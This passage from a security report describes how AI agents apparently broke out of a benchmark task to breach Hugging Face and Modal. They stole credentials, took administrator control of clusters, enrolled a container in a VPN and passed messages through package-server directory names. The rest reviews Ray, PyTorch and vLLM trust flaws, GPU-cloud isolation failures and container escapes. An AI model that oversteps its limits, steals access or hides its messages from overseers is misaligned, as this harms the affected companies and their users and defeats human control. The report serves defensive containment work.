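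OpenAI adds that the agents used the connector to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on July 12 they created a privileged pod in a connected cluster, and soon after they created a pod in another. By OpenAI's count, they went from running code in one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

A separate credential for each cluster would have kept a theft in one cluster from giving access to the next, provided that the Secrets in each cluster did not include credentials for the others. Narrower rights for the connector would have limited the damage even with a shared credential. OpenAI says the agents read the connector's Secret with a compromised worker's service-account token, which suggests that an account meant for processing datasets, or another account it could reach, could read the credential shared across the clusters.

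Stopping the privileged pod might not have protected the Secrets. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories in a Secret at 19:32, about 20 minutes before the time noze gives for root access on a node. The two companies may have timed different agents' actions, but if the order is right, the agents could read at least some Secrets without controlling a node.

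Two other keys extended the breach beyond Kubernetes. One could enroll machines in the company's virtual private network (VPN), which treats them as part of the internal network. The agents used this key to enroll the container they controlled on Modal. From there, they could reach 181 enrolled devices and get around network restrictions on Hugging Face's code. Keys that enroll only one named machine, or expire after a single use, would have made this harder.

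The other was a key for signing identity tokens. The agents could use it to make new tokens without requesting them from Hugging Face's systems. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in hardware that can sign with it but never releases it, and putting that hardware behind a service that checks what each token would permit. Without this check, an intruder could request any signature and would have little need to steal the key.

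### Where the two accounts differ

| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One agent | Many agents in separate runs |
| Nodes with root access | 11 | At least 1 |
| Administrator control | 2 clusters | 1 cluster, plus a privileged pod in another |
| Connector first used | July 11, 22:43 | Around midnight |
| First commands in the Modal container | July 9, 04:01 | July 9, 08:30 |

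Hugging Face saw a single stream of activity from outside, while METR counted about 700 agents that took part. OpenAI's node count is a minimum, so it does not contradict Hugging Face's. Where the accounts conflict on severity, Hugging Face's is more believable because it is more damaging to the company.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), another summary, reports that the agents were probing the cluster's control plane from 10:10 on July 11. That is six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed command on a worker. The agents may have read a service-account token through the file-reading flaw and used it from outside. If so, the intrusion began to widen before any foreign code ran.

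Neither account is complete. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis by outside researchers, describes over 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents left on the public internet for more than two months, stored in chains of shortened links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and that it had revoked the exposed keys in July, but it had not known about the list of links. It also said the code duplicated material it already had, so the 80,000 pieces do not mean that it missed tens of thousands of separate actions.

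### What the agents took and what they left alone

According to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related cybersecurity benchmark. The only customer records they read were data about search queries. They also read an internal database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it, and its network records rule out bulk copying.

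OpenAI gives a longer list of what the agents took from the company. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private CyberGym file, and took credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the company's internal messaging platform. "Customer content" is a narrow category, and an intruder could have done a lot of harm with these credentials without opening another customer's dataset.

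Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. However, the agents had a credential that could change some of the company's source code. On July 13 they opened a draft change and got the automated build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address. The change was never merged or released. According to trackr.live, a policy on what the build system would execute prevented malicious edits to the build scripts. The policy did not stop the program from contacting the outside address.

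### Detection and recovery

Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion. A language model sorted the security alerts, and the connections between them revealed the compromise. But the system did not rate the combined alerts as severe enough to page the person on call, and July 11 and 12 were a weekend. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, more than 39 hours after they became cluster administrators. The security team had already cut their network access by then.

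The agents used the connector nearly three hours after gaining root access on a node. A responder who was paged about the privileged pod at once and isolated the cluster could probably have stopped them from using it. By Sunday morning, it would have been too late to prevent this.

The agents made 7,677 of the 17,613 recorded actions on July 11, or about five a minute. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes Hugging Face as saying that a capable human could have exploited the same familiar weaknesses. Hugging Face says the agents differed in how many paths they tried, which made the successful one hard to see among the failures.

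Volume also made the investigation harder. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack code because they did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the agents' traffic. If it had replaced only those from the simple search, the other three quarters might have remained usable.

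Hugging Face closed both routes into the dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It blocked pods from reaching the metadata service and tightened its admission policies. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. That is probably far more than the eleven nodes, but once an intruder has had administrator rights, it is hard to be sure any machine in the cluster is clean.

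### Why the breach at Modal stayed in one container

The agents had taken over a container on Modal two days before they ran code at Hugging Face. A Modal customer had put a CyberGym application online without requiring a login, and the agents exploited it to gain root access inside the customer's container. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

Modal sells computing to strangers, so it has to assume that code in a customer's container may be hostile. Hugging Face also handled strangers' files, but on workers in a production cluster that could obtain credentials for the systems around them. The agents took over a program open to the public at both companies, and the one at Hugging Face gave them a way to get more authority, which the one at Modal apparently did not.

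The agents may not have seriously tested Modal's isolation. OpenAI describes no attempt to break out of the container, and the agents had little reason to try, because the container already gave them the internet access they wanted. The isolation protected Modal and its other customers, but protecting Hugging Face would have required limits on the container's outgoing traffic.

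## Ray and other cluster software that trusts its own network

The agents at Hugging Face had to steal credentials before they could send commands to a Kubernetes cluster. Until November 2025, the open-source version of Ray, another common orchestrator, didn't require credentials, so anyone who could connect to its control interface could run code on the cluster.

Ray runs a Python program across many machines. One machine, the head node, accepts jobs, divides them into tasks and assigns the tasks to worker nodes. Researchers submit jobs through an interface that Ray hosts alongside its dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. According to Ray's security documentation, Ray runs whatever code it receives and does not distinguish an experiment from the installation of malware. Anyone who can submit a job can therefore run code on every node, using the files, passwords and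 network connections available to Ray there.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that intruders had been taking over Ray clusters through this interface for at least seven months. It called the campaign ShadowRay. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities.

The intruders mainly used the clusters' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords. The compromised machines also held database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack, all of which the intruders could have taken. Some machines held login keys that worked on every machine built from the same template. In one case the program that managed Ray had administrator rights over Kubernetes, the system underneath it, so an intruder who controlled Ray could have gained control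 of Kubernetes too.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that a different group was using the same opening in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. This group spread through each cluster with Ray's own scheduling features. A Ray program can list the live nodes and ask for a task to run on a particular one, for example because that node already holds the data. The intruders submitted a job that listed every live node and placed a task on each. They needed no further password or software flaw to get from the head node to the workers, because a head node normally sends work to the workers. Such a job would look much like any other in the scheduler's records.

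The group mined cryptocurrency, stole database credentials and attacked websites by overloading them. It also used the clusters it controlled to search the internet for more clusters. One cluster it controlled had over a thousand nodes and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, a shared network drive gave access to a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say intruders could have stolen models from some machines, but do not report that anyone did.

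The intruders often limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the intruders' mining program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory, so a cluster's own dashboard is weak evidence about code designed to avoid detection.

Takedowns barely slowed the campaign and did not fix the weakness in the clusters. GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the group's account on November 5, and by November 10 the group was distributing its software from GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and the group had a new one within two hours.

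Reports of the campaigns often mix up the number of servers that strangers could reach with the number that intruders had taken over.

| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet | Thousands of servers | Over 200,000 servers, some of them decoys |
| Compromised | Hundreds of clusters, with thousands of servers | No total published |

The growth in exposed servers is uncertain too. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare more than 230,000 servers with "the few thousand" seen earlier, but a caption in the same report calls the rise tenfold, which would put the earlier figure above 20,000. They work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the larger number. The evidence for individual compromises is much stronger, because the dashboards displayed the intruders' jobs and their output.

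### Whether this was a flaw

In late 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four. The fifth was that Ray had no authentication, so it did not check who was connecting. Anyscale did not accept that this was a vulnerability.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that running submitted code is Ray's purpose. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can already have it run any program, so a bug that lets them do the same gives them nothing new. On this view, the security boundary lies around the cluster, and operators have to keep untrusted machines outside it. Anyscale worried that a login might offer only a "facade of security" and lead users to neglect network security, but promised to add one as an extra layer.

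Oligo answered that many operators did not keep untrusted machines out. Ray's official Kubernetes guide and many public templates had the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections. This removes one obstacle to reaching the dashboard from the internet, though it does not put the machine on the internet by itself. Experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the problem, and many security scanners skip disputed vulnerabilities. The US government's record of this one, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is still labeled "Disputed".

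Anyscale was right that a login would not make it safe to give strangers access to a cluster. But hundreds of compromised clusters show that a warning in the documentation was not enough. A login that was on by default would probably have stopped both campaigns at the first step, because the intruders got in by submitting jobs to clusters that didn't require one.

Keeping Ray off the internet was not always enough either. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a separate flaw that let a malicious web page run commands through Ray on a developer's own computer once the developer opened the page in certain browsers. The untrusted code came in through a program already on the trusted side. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in November 2025, but in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

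### What Ray has changed

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, can require a token, a secret that every request must include. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called this a first step toward security by default, but the feature came switched off. That default led to a repeat of the original dispute. The security company VulnCheck recorded it as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the body that oversees such records rejected the entry because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

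The token was still optional in August 2026. According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, with some exceptions, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. Operators of multi-node clusters on versions before 2.61 have to turn it on themselves.

Ray's token would stop a stranger from submitting jobs, but it does little to separate programs inside the cluster. Every node and every user's computer needs the same token. By default, Ray stores it in an unencrypted file, and it never expires. It also crosses the network unencrypted unless encryption is set up separately. OpenAI's shared package-server credential had a similar weakness.

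Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes now have stronger security options. Chen, Jiang and colleagues announced network rules, logins tied to Kubernetes permissions, and automatic management of the certificates that machines use to verify each other and encrypt their traffic.

### The same assumption elsewhere

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, has a distributed package that lets the processes of one training job exchange data across nodes. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that this package has no authorization and sends messages unencrypted. The package's components accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". The policy therefore restricts the package to internal networks. A researcher reported a way to run code through the package, but several parties disputed the report, according to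 OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024). They said the behavior was intended, as Ray's makers had said about Ray.

vLLM, a popular program for serving models, uses PyTorch's distributed package and inherits its assumption. vLLM's security documentation describes all traffic between nodes as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. This traffic includes the stored intermediate results of users' conversations. A flaw in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* let anyone on the network read internal messages that could include users' requests.

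vLLM lets operators set the private network address that nodes should use to transfer intermediate results. But PyTorch's coordination service listened on all of the machine's network connections regardless of that setting, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. An operator who had entered a private address could reasonably have believed that this kept the service private, when only a firewall would have done so.

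vLLM's public side is also only partly protected, because the key an operator can require for requests covers only some of the server's functions. Without a key, anyone who can reach the server can use other functions to get answers from the model or pause it for everyone. The documentation recommends a gateway that blocks everything except the functions users need.

Some of these weaknesses spread when developers copied code between projects. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models, loaded pickled messages from the network without checking who had sent them. Pickle is a format Python programs use to store and send objects, and loading a pickled object can run code hidden in it. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with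 a note that it was adapted from vLLM. An operator who switched from one of these inference servers to another might therefore have kept the same flaw.

The developers repaired it in different ways:

- Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry data without running code.
- NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from someone who knows a shared secret.
- vLLM had already moved to a new engine that does not have the flaw. It left the old one unrepaired because, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the fix was "fairly invasive" and few users were likely to need it.
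- SGLang's fixes were incomplete in November 2025, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had none.

The first repair is the strongest for containment. A shared secret blocks processes that lack it, but a process that has it can presumably still send a message that runs code on another node.

Lumelsky also found thousands of internet-facing connections of the kind these servers use for messages, but *ShadowMQ* reports no compromises through them.

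### What authentication and encryption would cost

PyTorch's policy cites performance as the reason for leaving out both protections but gives no figures. A rough calculation suggests that performance is a good reason not to encrypt bulk data, but a poor reason not to check who is connecting.

GPUs in a cluster like Beam's each have a 50 GB per second connection to the scale-out network. Suppose that one processor core can encrypt 5 GB per second. Encrypting the traffic in software at full speed would then take

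50 / 5 = 10 cores per GPU

at the sending end, and about as many at the receiving end to decrypt it. For a server with eight GPUs, that is 80 cores just for sending. Software encryption would also prevent the direct memory-to-memory transfers that help make these networks fast. Network cards that encrypt the data themselves would avoid much of this cost.

Authentication can be far cheaper if it happens once, when two machines connect. Suppose that each of 1,000 nodes connects to all the others and that every check takes 1 millisecond of computing at each end. Each node would spend

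999 × 0.001 ≈ 1 second

on these checks at the start of a job that may run for weeks. Both calculations use assumed speeds, but even a hundredfold error in the second would cost under two minutes. Job submissions and other control messages are also tiny compared with the data that GPUs exchange, so encrypting those should cost little.

The larger burden of authentication is probably the time it takes people to manage. Someone has to put a secret or certificate on every machine, replace it when necessary, and keep it out of logs and shared code. When Ray's token authentication is on, a node without the token cannot join the cluster, and monitoring tools may need a copy too. Certificates that expire during a long training run can interrupt it. Anyscale had postponed authentication partly because it was complex to build and might break existing programs. Without authentication, a researcher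 can start and connect a cluster with a few commands.

This saves real effort, and it is a reasonable choice when one team controls every program on an isolated network.

### When the model's code is inside

Clusters that run model-written code no longer meet that condition. A firewall around each cluster would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns, which came from outside, but it doesn't restrict code already inside. Oligo's count of 200,000 exposed servers would not include a cluster hidden from internet scans, but that cluster's control interface could still be open to every process within it. In 2026, Saglam advised Ray users that every host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work".

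A developer might use one Ray cluster both to train a model and to run the programs the model writes. If the cluster doesn't require a token, any of these programs can submit a job to the nodes that hold the weights. If it does, a program running under the same user account as Ray can read the token from its file and do the same. In both cases the program uses Ray as its makers intended, so there is no flaw to patch, and the weights are protected only as long as the model doesn't try to reach them.

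The boundary between runs is just as weak. Ray can run several jobs in one cluster, but it does not isolate them from each other, and it has no access controls for the developers who use the cluster. One run could interfere with another's work or read its results. According to Ray's documentation, operators should run only trusted code and use separate clusters for workloads that need isolation.

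Encrypting the traffic between nodes protects against someone listening on the network, but it would not change much here, because a process that has taken over a node can read the data before encryption or after decryption.

Putting each program in a container helps only if the container cannot reach Ray's interfaces or read the token. The same applies to PyTorch's and vLLM's internal connections. So a firewall, or an equivalent such as a separate InfiniBand partition, has to separate the sandboxes from the training nodes, in addition to protecting the whole cluster. DeepSeek follows this principle by permitting only one path between its GPU servers and its sandboxes.

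That path also needs care, because the trainer has to get the results of the model's work back. If a sandbox returns a result as a pickled object and the trainer loads it, the model's code can run on the trusted side even if the firewall works correctly. A plain data format, like the ones Meta and Modular switched to, avoids this.

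## What tests of 25 GPU cloud providers found

A firewall or network partition confines a model's code only if someone has configured it correctly. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested security at 25 companies that rent out GPU clusters. At several, one customer could see other customers' systems, and at one, the testers showed that a customer could run code in another's environment.

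Most of these companies are neoclouds, cloud providers that specialize in renting GPUs. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a provider's mistakes can affect the machines that hold the most capable models.

### How the testers worked

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests on 32 clusters that the providers supplied. The testers logged in as ordinary customers, checked settings, and compared the installed software with the oldest versions that fix known flaws. They did not look for new flaws, and some of the public descriptions of flaws they worked from were over three years old. When a problem looked serious, they built a demonstration, partly using AI models. In the most serious case, they attacked a second customer account of their own.

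The testers told every provider what they had found and set a 90-day deadline. Before publishing, they checked each fix or got written confirmation of it, so the only evidence for some fixes is the provider's word. If a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told its customers and investors.

The tests are good evidence that these failures occur, but poor evidence of how common they are. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) says that SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers, so the 25 tested are about 8% of them, and they are not a random sample. The results could be biased in either direction, because a provider that expects a public rating may prepare its best cluster or may rush to hand over an unfinished one, as one provider said it had.

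SemiAnalysis also sells research and consulting about this industry, and alarming results attract readers. It had strong views before it started, writing when it launched its ratings that the industry's bar was "lower than you can imagine". It leaves most of the failing providers unnamed and doesn't say how many of the 25 had each problem, so outsiders can't check the "most" in the title.

Two other sources lend some support to the test results. The maker of one product involved confirmed the worst finding. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one that he would trust with customers' work. This is one buyer's opinion, though he did have to choose a provider.

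### How InfiniBand separates customers

Customers of a GPU cloud often share the scale-out network, even when they don't share servers. On an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager finds and configures every device, and separates customers by assigning their devices to partitions.

Each ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's security guidelines, two devices can communicate only if they are in the same partition and at least one is a full member. The server's network adapter checks this, and the switch it plugs into can check it again.

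Every device also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach it. In a safe setup, the manager is a full member and customers' machines are limited members, so they can talk to the manager but not to each other. The key for a limited member is 0x7FFF and the key for a full member is 0xFFFF, a difference of one bit. If a provider gives customers the full-member key, their machines can all talk to each other through the default partition.

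A management key, rather than a partition key, protects the packets that the subnet manager uses to map and configure the fabric. Devices drop configuration commands that have the wrong management key. At weaker protection settings, they still respond to read requests without the key and reject only changes. Another key protects sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, a directory of what is on the fabric.

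NVIDIA's own guidelines state that the keys on such a fabric work as access tokens and play no part in cryptography, although its announcement of ready-made security settings describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated". The separation depends on every adapter and switch having the right entries in its tables.

### Two misconfigured fabrics

On one fabric, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left them as full members of the default partition. It had also set the directory's key incorrectly. The testers stopped after querying the directory, which returned 532 hostnames and endpoints. Some of these revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions.

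The list of names did not by itself give the testers any model weights. But their machines were full members of the default partition, so they may also have been able to exchange traffic with the others on the list. PyTorch's distributed package runs whatever work it receives from the network, so on a fabric like this, someone who can see a training node could also take control of it. The testers did not try this.

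Nanos and colleagues told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the directory's key. Oracle runs InfiniBand for customers who have full control of their servers. It keeps the default partition because the subnet manager needs it, but makes every customer's machine a limited member. Limited membership alone would not have protected the directory, because limited members can still reach the subnet manager's machine, where the directory also runs. Oracle also requires a key for sensitive directory requests.

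On the other fabric, the testers' four nodes were correctly set up as full members of their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, and the provider had set no management key. The four nodes failed a basic test of whether they could reach each other, yet they could see 80 nodes on the fabric.

Nanos and colleagues blame the partition settings. The missing management key probably also contributed, because tools that map a fabric can use management packets, which ignore partitions. That would explain why the nodes could detect so many machines but couldn't reach their own neighbors. If so, a failed connection test is weak evidence that a fabric is isolated.

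The missing key could have been a more serious problem than the visible nodes. Oracle warns that without such protection, any customer's machine could in theory send commands that reconfigure parts of the fabric. The provider said the cluster was not fully prepared for production and that it had left out the key in the rush to deliver the machines. On the same cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave root access to every node.

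At least one of the InfiniBand tests predates the 2026 round. SemiAnalysis reported visible endpoints at one provider, from a test it dates to November 2025. The provider said it fixed its keys by the end of that year. In April 2026 its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the sentence about the endpoints, but SemiAnalysis kept it.

NVIDIA concedes that customers underuse InfiniBand's isolation features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It offers preset profiles so that operators don't have to configure each key by hand. The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile turns on partitions, but NVIDIA lists full protection with management keys only under "Secured Bare Metal Cloud". An operator who chose "Bare Metal Cloud" might still lack the protection that was missing on the 80-node fabric.

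### One Kubernetes cluster under several customers

The most serious finding came from a provider that used vCluster, software that gives each customer a virtual Kubernetes control plane. To the customer, this looks like a separate cluster, but the provider ran different customers' containers on the same nodes of one real cluster, which had its own shared control plane.

The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other customers' namespaces (the areas into which Kubernetes divides a cluster), along with labels and hardware details of the nodes. When they looked further, they found three more faults:

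- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The provider had not correctly enforced the rule that blocks network traffic unless someone has allowed it.
- Every node's kubelet, the program that starts containers on the control plane's orders, had a public internet address.

Together, these problems gave the testers three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code in its environment. They built one in an afternoon with an AI model's help and used it against their second account. The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months.

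One real customer on this cluster was a company that serves open-weight models to the public. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and might have been able to change the replies. If a user's agent harness runs commands from replies without asking, an intruder who changed a reply could have run commands on that user's computer. These models' weights were already public, but the same sharing could have exposed a private model's weights.

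vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) blames the provider's configuration. vCluster's documentation tells providers who need strong isolation to give each customer private nodes. A separate control plane keeps one customer from giving orders to another's programs through Kubernetes, but it does nothing about an escape from a container on a node they share. The company has an interest in blaming the configuration, but SemiAnalysis reaches the same conclusion.

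Still, as with Ray, a warning in the documentation was not enough. vCluster made private nodes, the recommended option, generally available only in August 2025. If this provider's copy of vCluster was as old as its other software, it did not have that option until it upgraded. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, also used vCluster on shared nodes in an early service, and later spent years building its own replacement.

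### One key behind every dashboard

Another provider gave its customers a web dashboard with measurements from their machines. When the testers first opened it, it also showed one machine that belonged to someone else. They reported this, and the provider fixed the dashboard.

The exposure arose because the dashboard connected to Prometheus, the database that stored the measurements, with an access key that could read every customer's records. Only the display filtered the records, so anyone who used the key directly, as the testers did, could bypass the filter. The customers included banks, telephone companies, research institutions and the intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The provider fixed the exposure within a week.

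Nanos and colleagues found project names, the names of running programs, request counts for served models, and live figures for GPU use in these records. They do not report finding prompts or weights. The information they found would help an intruder choose a target. The GPU figures also showed which machines were idle, which would help someone run programs on another customer's GPUs without being noticed.

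Agents might also be able to pass messages through shared monitoring. OpenAI's agents had communicated by putting text into directory names on a package server, and a monitoring system that collects program names and lets everyone read them could be used the same way. There is no report of anyone doing this, but an operator who wants to keep runs apart would have to treat the monitoring database like any other shared service.

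### A privileged helper outside the container

A container that uses a GPU needs access to the driver on its host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit sets up this access when the container starts. One of the toolkit's helper programs runs on the host with high privileges, because an ordinary program inside the container would not have permission to do this.

*NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this arrangement. The helper accepted certain settings from the container image, which a malicious image could use to make the helper load the image's own code. That code ran with root access on the host, bypassing the container's restrictions.

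Zero Day Initiative (2025), a program that reports flaws found by researchers to software makers, attributes the flaw to missing restrictions on what the helper inherited. The mistake was small, but it shows a general weakness of GPU containers. The container restricts the code inside it, while the helper runs outside with the host's privileges. If untrusted input can control the helper, code in the container can use it to act on the host without having to defeat the container's restrictions.

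CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reprints NVIDIA's bulletin of July 15, 2025, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10 and lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit as the fix. When SemiAnalysis ran its tests at least eight months after the bulletin, some providers still had vulnerable versions. At several of these providers, the test image escaped from its container and gained root access to the host machine.

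Exploiting the flaw requires the hostile code to be in the image before the container starts, so a model running commands inside an existing container would also have needed to get its own image started. That is plausible, since OpenAI's agents managed to put their own image in the package server's cache. A sandbox with no GPU does not need the helper.

Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024. It concluded that operators should add at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

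### What the virtual machine added

At the providers where the test image escaped, the "host" it took over was itself a virtual machine. A hypervisor still separated the testers from other customers, and the testers did not try to break through it.

Nanos and colleagues call this a good example of layered security. That is a fair description of the design, since a customer who escaped the container still had another boundary to cross. But nobody attacked that boundary, so the tests didn't measure how strong it was. In their summary of findings, Nanos and colleagues also mention breakouts from virtual machines on shared servers, but they give no details.

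Cloud companies are moving toward running containers in their own virtual machines. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division now offers this, and links the need for it to the rise of AI agents.

How much a second boundary helps depends on who maintains it. Suppose that each boundary has a 10% chance of an unpatched, exploitable flaw at any given time. If the chances are independent, both boundaries are open at once

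0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. Now suppose that the flaws are concentrated among careless operators. One operator in five leaves each boundary open half the time, and the others never do. Each boundary is still open 10% of the time on average, but both are open

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

of the time. The second boundary then cuts the risk by half instead of by nine-tenths. These numbers are invented, but real flaws do seem to cluster. One low-rated provider failed all four of the version checks that Nanos and colleagues display for it, covering NVIDIA's CUDA software, two container programs and network-card firmware.

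Results also varied within single companies. Microsoft's Azure passed the checks on two container components in one environment, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in another. A provider's good rating is therefore only a rough guide to the cluster a particular customer gets.

### Poor maintenance and poor design

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake can expose one customer to another. By that standard, most of their findings involve a mistake that an engineer could correct quickly and a bad design that made it dangerous.

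| Finding | What the provider could correct | What made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 532 visible endpoints | Default partition membership and the directory's key | Customers shared one fabric |
| Code running across accounts | Old software, missing traffic rules, public kubelets | Customers shared nodes |
| Everyone's measurements readable | The access key's permissions | Only the display separated customers |
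| Escape through NVIDIA's helper | An outdated toolkit | A privileged program handled untrusted images |

Better maintenance would have prevented a lot of this. Only a few of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patched once a month or less often. On a monthly cycle, a new fix waits 15 days on average if bulletins arrive at random. The testers needed an afternoon to turn known faults into a working attack, so even providers that patch on schedule every month leave an intruder plenty of time. NVIDIA gives cloud providers early notice of some flaws through a program that lets them prepare a patch before the public announcement.

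An operator that isolates customers only with containers will be exposed again when someone finds the next escape, however quickly it patches known flaws. Separate nodes or virtual machines cost more and use the hardware less flexibly, but they give the operator some protection until the new flaw is patched. The tests revealed no fundamental limit that would stop a provider from adding them.

SemiAnalysis's list of bad designs also includes storage without separate networks, and giving customers access to management controllers or to the computers inside network cards.

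### What dedicated servers solve and what they leave

Nanos and colleagues say that frontier AI developers usually rent bare metal, meaning whole physical servers without a provider's hypervisor, and generally give the provider only read access to its own systems. A container escape on such a server doesn't expose other customers' data, because no other customer is using it. A developer that also runs its own Kubernetes cluster and monitoring avoids the shared versions that failed in the tests.

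The network may still be shared, and bare metal makes it harder to protect because each customer has root access to a server and its network adapter. InfiniBand's designers assumed that one trusted organization would run everything. Oracle found that a customer with root access can change the adapter's hardware identifier, which the subnet manager uses to assign the adapter to a partition. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* had called such spoofing "nearly impossible", but NVIDIA's guidelines treat it as a real risk and describe a defense.

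By default, the subnet manager isolates devices with duplicate identifiers, so a device that copies a customer's identifier can cut that customer off. To prevent this, Oracle records every identifier at the factory and configures the subnet manager with the device that belongs at each switch port. If a different device appears at a port, the manager disables only that port. Oracle also gives every device its own management key and replaces the keys daily.

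Depending on its settings, a device may stop enforcing its management key if it receives nothing from the subnet manager for long enough, so that a replacement manager can take over. Oracle says it covers this gap by configuring the adapters to block management packets from the customer's operating system and locking that setting before handing over the server. It also says it requires signed adapter firmware, so a customer can't install a version without the restrictions. Oracle's account of its own service suggests that keeping networks separate takes considerable work.

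Nanos and colleagues criticize providers that pass dedicated servers from one customer to the next without reinstalling them from scratch.

All these protections only keep customers apart, which is the larger gap for a developer worried about its own model. Renting whole servers would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI or Hugging Face, because they moved around inside a single company's systems. The developer has to build the same separations inside its own cluster, including a monitoring system that doesn't hold a key giving access to everything.

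Poorly secured providers could matter even to developers that don't rent from them. After SemiAnalysis published its results, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that agents that escape in future will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. They would need the model's weights to do this, but an intruder that had the weights could have used the exposed dashboard at one provider to find idle GPUs.

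## Shared storage as a route between jobs

A developer that rents whole servers still has to connect them to storage that many jobs use. Jobs can then affect each other through files, even if a firewall stops their machines from communicating directly.

### Why jobs share files

Every node in a training job needs the same code, settings and dataset. Each node also saves its own part of the checkpoint. If a node fails, the scheduler restarts the job on a different set of nodes, which need all the parts. The checkpoint would be useless if one part existed only on the failed node's disk. Engineers also want logs in a shared place, so they can still read them after a node fails. Caches hold the results of slow preparation, such as text already converted into numbers, so that other jobs don't have to repeat it.

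Shared storage creates three risks. A job could read another job's data, such as a checkpoint. It could change something that another job will load. Or it could leave something for a later job to find, as OpenAI's agents did in the package server's cache. Files in shared storage outlast the job that wrote them, so deleting the job's container doesn't remove them.

The last risk is probably the hardest to remove. An operator can deny a job access to other jobs' files, but nearly every job has to write its results somewhere, and something else usually has to read them.

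File permissions that work well when every node is secure may fail once one is compromised. NFS, a common protocol for network file systems, traditionally relies on each node to report which user is requesting a file, so someone with root access to a node can claim to be a different user.

### SAP AI Core, 2024

The clearest public demonstration involves AI Core, a service run by the business software maker SAP, on which customers train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how its researchers used an ordinary customer account and a training job to gain administrator control of the service's Kubernetes cluster. SAP fixed the flaws in May 2024.

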